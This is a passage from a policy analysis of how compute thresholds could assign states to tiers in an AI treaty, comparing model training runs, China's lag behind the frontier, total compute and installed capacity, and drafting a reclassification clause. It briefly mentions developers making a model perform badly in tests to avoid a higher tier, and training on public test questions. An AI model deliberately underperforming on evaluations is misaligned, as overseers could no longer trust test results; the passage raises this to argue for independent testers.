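| GPT-4 | United States | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 121.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
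| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

By these estimates, xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower. For scale, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5. The uncertainty ranges for Grok 4 and GPT-5 overlap, so the two may be equally capable. Alibaba released its Qwen3 model in the same month as Grok 4. It used about a hundredth as much compute as Grok 4 and scored only 1.6 points lower.

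Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," Lohn said. A state with a rich developer could cross a threshold in the same way without especially good researchers.

The comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI gives both compute estimates its lowest confidence grade and says its figures for Grok 4 depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The Chinese estimates are more reliable, and the gap there is so wide that a tenfold error would not close it.

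China's position in December 2026 is the hardest case for the indicator. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

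The gap in known run sizes is much wider. GLM-4-Plus, China's largest known run, used about a twenty-eighth of the published compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold a year, China would be about two years behind. China's known sites are also small. Huawei's site at Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how much a developer can gain without a new pretraining run. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of July's Kimi K3 with further post-training. In October, K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, although Astra probably came from the largest run in the world. Kimi K3's pretraining may have taken only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

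Other measurements put Chinese developers further behind. Epoch finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because developers trained their models to do well on the public questions. Raschka adds that closed-model companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Even a ten-month lag is less than half of what the known run sizes suggest.

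Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the best case for compute as an indicator. It argues that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference through efficiency. Developers with less compute can invent better algorithms, but the leaders can too, and they can run more experiments. Each group can also copy the other's methods. The most useful shortcut is to train on the output of leading models, which Epoch AI thinks might reduce the compute needed severalfold but probably not tenfold.

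If that is right, Chinese developers are close to the frontier partly because American companies sell access to their best models. Run size would become a better guide to capability if those companies kept more of their models private. But the argument is mainly about a company's total compute. Epoch itself notes that the best American and Chinese models don't always come from the largest runs.

### From one company's run to a state's ability

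Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent over slightly later periods. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of the FLOP was probably higher. But each percentage covers the final runs for all of a company's released models, so its largest run accounted for a smaller share.

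Some of the work outside a developer's largest run allows it to train its next model. A state whose companies run thousands of experiments may be better prepared for the future than one whose only company put all its resources into a single run, even if that run is larger than any in the first state.

The company behind a run may also put its computing capacity to other uses later. xAI trained Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that xAI had less than half of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of that year. xAI has since agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. This makes no difference to the United States, which has several leading developers, but a state with only one could lose the ability to repeat its largest run while that run remained on record.

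A state can also lose the people who carried out a large run. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in March 2024, four months after the company announced Inflection-2, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If Microsoft had been a foreign company, the United States would have lost most of the team, but the run would still have counted as American.

On the other hand, State A still has its model after the developer stops training. It can run copies on as many chips as it can find, and train the model further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its parameters came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. State A's model does lose value over time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, after two years a new run of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to match it.

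One run can also be enough to create a danger. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer trained nothing else, and twelve weaker models together don't necessarily pose the same threat. The largest run is therefore a sensible basis for duties that concern a particular model, such as protecting its parameters from theft. It is less suitable for duties that concern what the state might train next, such as admitting inspectors to data centres.

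A large run also requires chips, electricity and skilled engineers at the same time. A state can buy chips and leave them idle, but its developers must keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Crossing the threshold therefore deserves attention even if the resulting model is disappointing.

### Total compute and installed capacity

The simplest alternative to a maximum is the total compute of all the state's runs in a period:

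$$T_s(t) = \sum_{r \in R_s(t)} C(r)$$

Total training compute reflects how much training each state has done, which is 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP for State B and 2 × 10^26 for State A. A total would also be steadier than the largest run when a developer changed its methods. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

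Independent errors partly cancel out when estimates are added together. With the log-normal errors assumed earlier, the standard deviation is 79 per cent of the average for a single estimate and 23 per cent for the total of twelve equal runs. The total is 27 per cent too high on average, because doubling a figure adds more FLOP than halving it removes, but a treaty body could correct for that.

The drawback of using total training compute is that a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP add up to the same total as one run of 10^26 FLOP, though none of them would produce a leading model. A full total would also require records of small runs, which public databases most often miss. Counting only runs above 10^25 FLOP would largely solve both problems, but it would still leave out most experiments unless the treaty counted those as runs.

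Installed capacity, the combined speed of a state's AI chips, changes more gradually than either measure of training and doesn't depend on how developers divide their work. State A would need about 65,000 H100s to complete its run in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, not far below State B's 77,000. A capacity test would probably put both states in the same tier.

But it would also count chips that have nothing to do with advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. Much of Meta's capacity went to choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A country with a big social media company or cloud industry could therefore seem more advanced in AI than it is.

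A measure of capacity also needs a rule for attributing computing, since Epoch AI points out that the computing a developer uses is not the same as the computing it owns. Speed in FLOP/s does not fully measure a chip's usefulness, because running a model depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

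Total compute is a better measure than capacity to use alongside the largest run, because it measures training that developers actually did. Capacity is more useful as a reason to ask questions, particularly when a state has many chips but few declared runs.

### Giving the state a chance to answer

If crossing the threshold moved a state up automatically, the treaty body couldn't correct for any of these weaknesses. If it only opened a review, the government could delay the decision by withholding evidence. A rebuttable presumption would avoid both problems. The state would move up after a fixed time unless it showed it didn't belong in the higher tier.

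The EU's AI Act treats models this way. Under Article 52, a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. When the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

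The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar rebuttable presumption for "gatekeepers", the large online platforms that must follow extra competition rules. In February 2024, five months after the investigations opened, Apple and Microsoft persuaded the Commission not to designate iMessage, Bing and two other Microsoft services. ByteDance failed to rebut the presumption for TikTok, and the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge in July 2024.

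A state might argue that its run had failed, or that its model was no better than those of states in the lower tier. A government whose developer had closed and sold its chips might also have a case, but only if it could account for every copy of the model. The treaty body should use its own testers, because a developer that wanted to stay in the lower tier could make its model perform badly. A government's promise not to do another large run should not be enough, because the existing model would then be subject to no extra duties.

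A treaty also needs a procedure for reclassifying states below the threshold. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper after a market investigation, even if the company does not meet the numerical thresholds. Without a similar power, a treaty body could not reclassify a state like China, whose models are much better than one would expect from the size of its known training runs.

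### How long should a state have to stay above the line?

Existing rules that move countries or companies between classes usually wait to see whether a change lasts.

| Rule | How long the condition must hold | Time before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the UN's list of least developed countries | Two consecutive reviews, three years apart | Usually three years |
| Losing the EU's standard trade preferences because of rising income | Three consecutive years | One year |
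| Presumption of gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act | User numbers in each of three financial years | Six months after designation |

The United Nations reviews its list of least developed countries every three years, using three tests: income per head, health and education, and economic and environmental vulnerability. A country normally has to pass two of them at two reviews in a row before it can leave the list, though a high enough income alone is sufficient. The General Assembly can also allow more time to prepare. In 2021 it gave Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal five years because of the pandemic.

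The EU's Generalised Scheme of Preferences lowers tariffs for developing countries. Under the scheme's 2012 regulation, a country loses its standard preferences after the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or high-income for three years running.

These delays protect countries from losing help because of one unusually good year. High export prices can raise a poor country's income temporarily, and losing preferences too early could damage its industries. The delay in the Digital Markets Act exists because the law is aimed at companies with an "entrenched and durable position", which takes time to demonstrate, but the Commission can act sooner if it expects a company to gain such a position in the near future.

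A three-year wait would be poorly suited to AI. The world's largest run would become 125 times larger over that period at fivefold annual growth, and about four times larger even at the recent pace of 1.6-fold. If algorithms improved threefold a year, developers could by then match the original model with a twenty-seventh of the compute.

Waiting before reclassifying a state is also less necessary with training runs than with income, because a country has to earn its income again each year, while a trained model remains available after the run. One well-documented run above the threshold should therefore be enough to move a state up, with a short period for its government to prepare.

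The case for waiting is much stronger when a state wants to move to a lower tier. A rolling window, such as the past 24 months, would keep State A in the higher tier while its model was still useful. The threshold for leaving the higher tier should also be lower than the threshold for entering it, so that a state near the line doesn't keep switching tiers. The UN takes a similar approach with its list of least developed countries, setting the income level for leaving the list 20 per cent above the level for joining it.

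### Staying just under the line

Heim and Koessler argue that evading a threshold is partly self-defeating, but this applies much less to a developer that stops just short of it. Cutting a run from 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP reduces it by a tenth. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance to a third each year, the developer would recover that loss in about five weeks, while a developer that had wanted a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about two years.

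The treaty body should therefore expect many runs just under any important threshold. Companies respond similarly to other thresholds. In France, many labour rules begin to apply at 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many firms just below that size.

The Digital Markets Act forbids companies to divide up their services to get around its thresholds. A treaty could likewise forbid developers to split a run, but it would be hard to prove that a company chose 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid treaty duties. A second threshold for total compute would work without proof of intent. Even if State B kept each run small, every run would bring it closer to that threshold.

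Governments and developers could also time runs to avoid or delay reclassification. If the treaty counted only runs after its entry into force, developers would have a reason to finish their largest runs before then. Counting runs from the two years before entry into force would remove that incentive. Under annual reporting, a developer could delay its report by nearly a year by finishing a run just after the deadline, which is another reason to require a report each time a threshold is crossed.

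In most countries, private companies choose the size of their training runs, and the government must accept the consequences. One company's decision could bring inspectors to the data centres of all its domestic competitors. Those competitors might press the government to keep the company's runs below the threshold. A government could also use the threat of reclassification to extract promises from its largest developer.

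Some governments might prefer the higher tier, especially if it came with prestige or more votes in the treaty body, so they would have a reason to exaggerate the size of their training runs. Transformer describes a doubtful suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2025, when other estimates were closer to 10^26. The treaty body should ask every government for the same records, whether or not it wants to move up.

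### A draft clause applied to States A and B

A clause that combined these repairs might read as follows. The numbers are only examples and would need regular revision as runs grew.

1. The treaty body reviews a member's tier if:
   - a run that the treaty attributes to the member exceeds 10^26 FLOP;
   - the member's completed runs above 10^25 FLOP total more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP in any 12 months; or
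   - a third of the members request a review, citing test results or computing capacity.
2. If an outside estimate exceeds either compute figure, the member has 30 days to supply the developer's records. The treaty body opens a review if the records confirm the crossing or the member doesn't supply them.
3. In a review on compute grounds, the member moves to the higher tier after 60 days unless it shows that it cannot develop or operate advanced AI. It must report all its large runs from the day the review opens.
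4. A member may move down once 24 months have passed in which it completed no run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its total stayed below 2.5 × 10^26 in every 12-month period.
5. If a developer divides a run to avoid this clause, the treaty body adds the parts together.

Suppose State A's run takes 90 days and State B completes one of its runs each month.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for review | Largest run | Total compute |
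| Review opens | Day 45 of its run | End of month 7 |
| Higher tier begins | Day 105 | About the end of month 9 |
| Earliest move down | Two years after its run ends | Two years after its last run above 5 × 10^25 |

Both states therefore reach the higher tier within a year. If the only trigger were a threshold for the largest run, State B would never reach that tier. State A could try to rebut the presumption, but having stopped training would not be enough while it could still operate its model.

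State B could avoid the higher tier by halving its training to six runs a year, for a total of 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the treaty had no threshold for total compute, it could do as many runs of that size as it had chips for.

The clause also covers the state that had five runs with a true size of 7 × 10^25 FLOP each. Outsiders would probably think that at least one had crossed the threshold, and the government would have to supply records. Accurate records would show that the largest run was below 10^26 FLOP and the total was 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so no review would follow.

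China would be harder to deal with. On the figures public in December 2026, neither compute ground would apply to it, even though its best models are only months behind the leaders. Other members would have to request a review based on those models' test results. China would then face no automatic deadline, since the presumption in paragraph 3 applies only to reviews on compute grounds. The treaty body would need China's training records to find out whether the country had already crossed either threshold.
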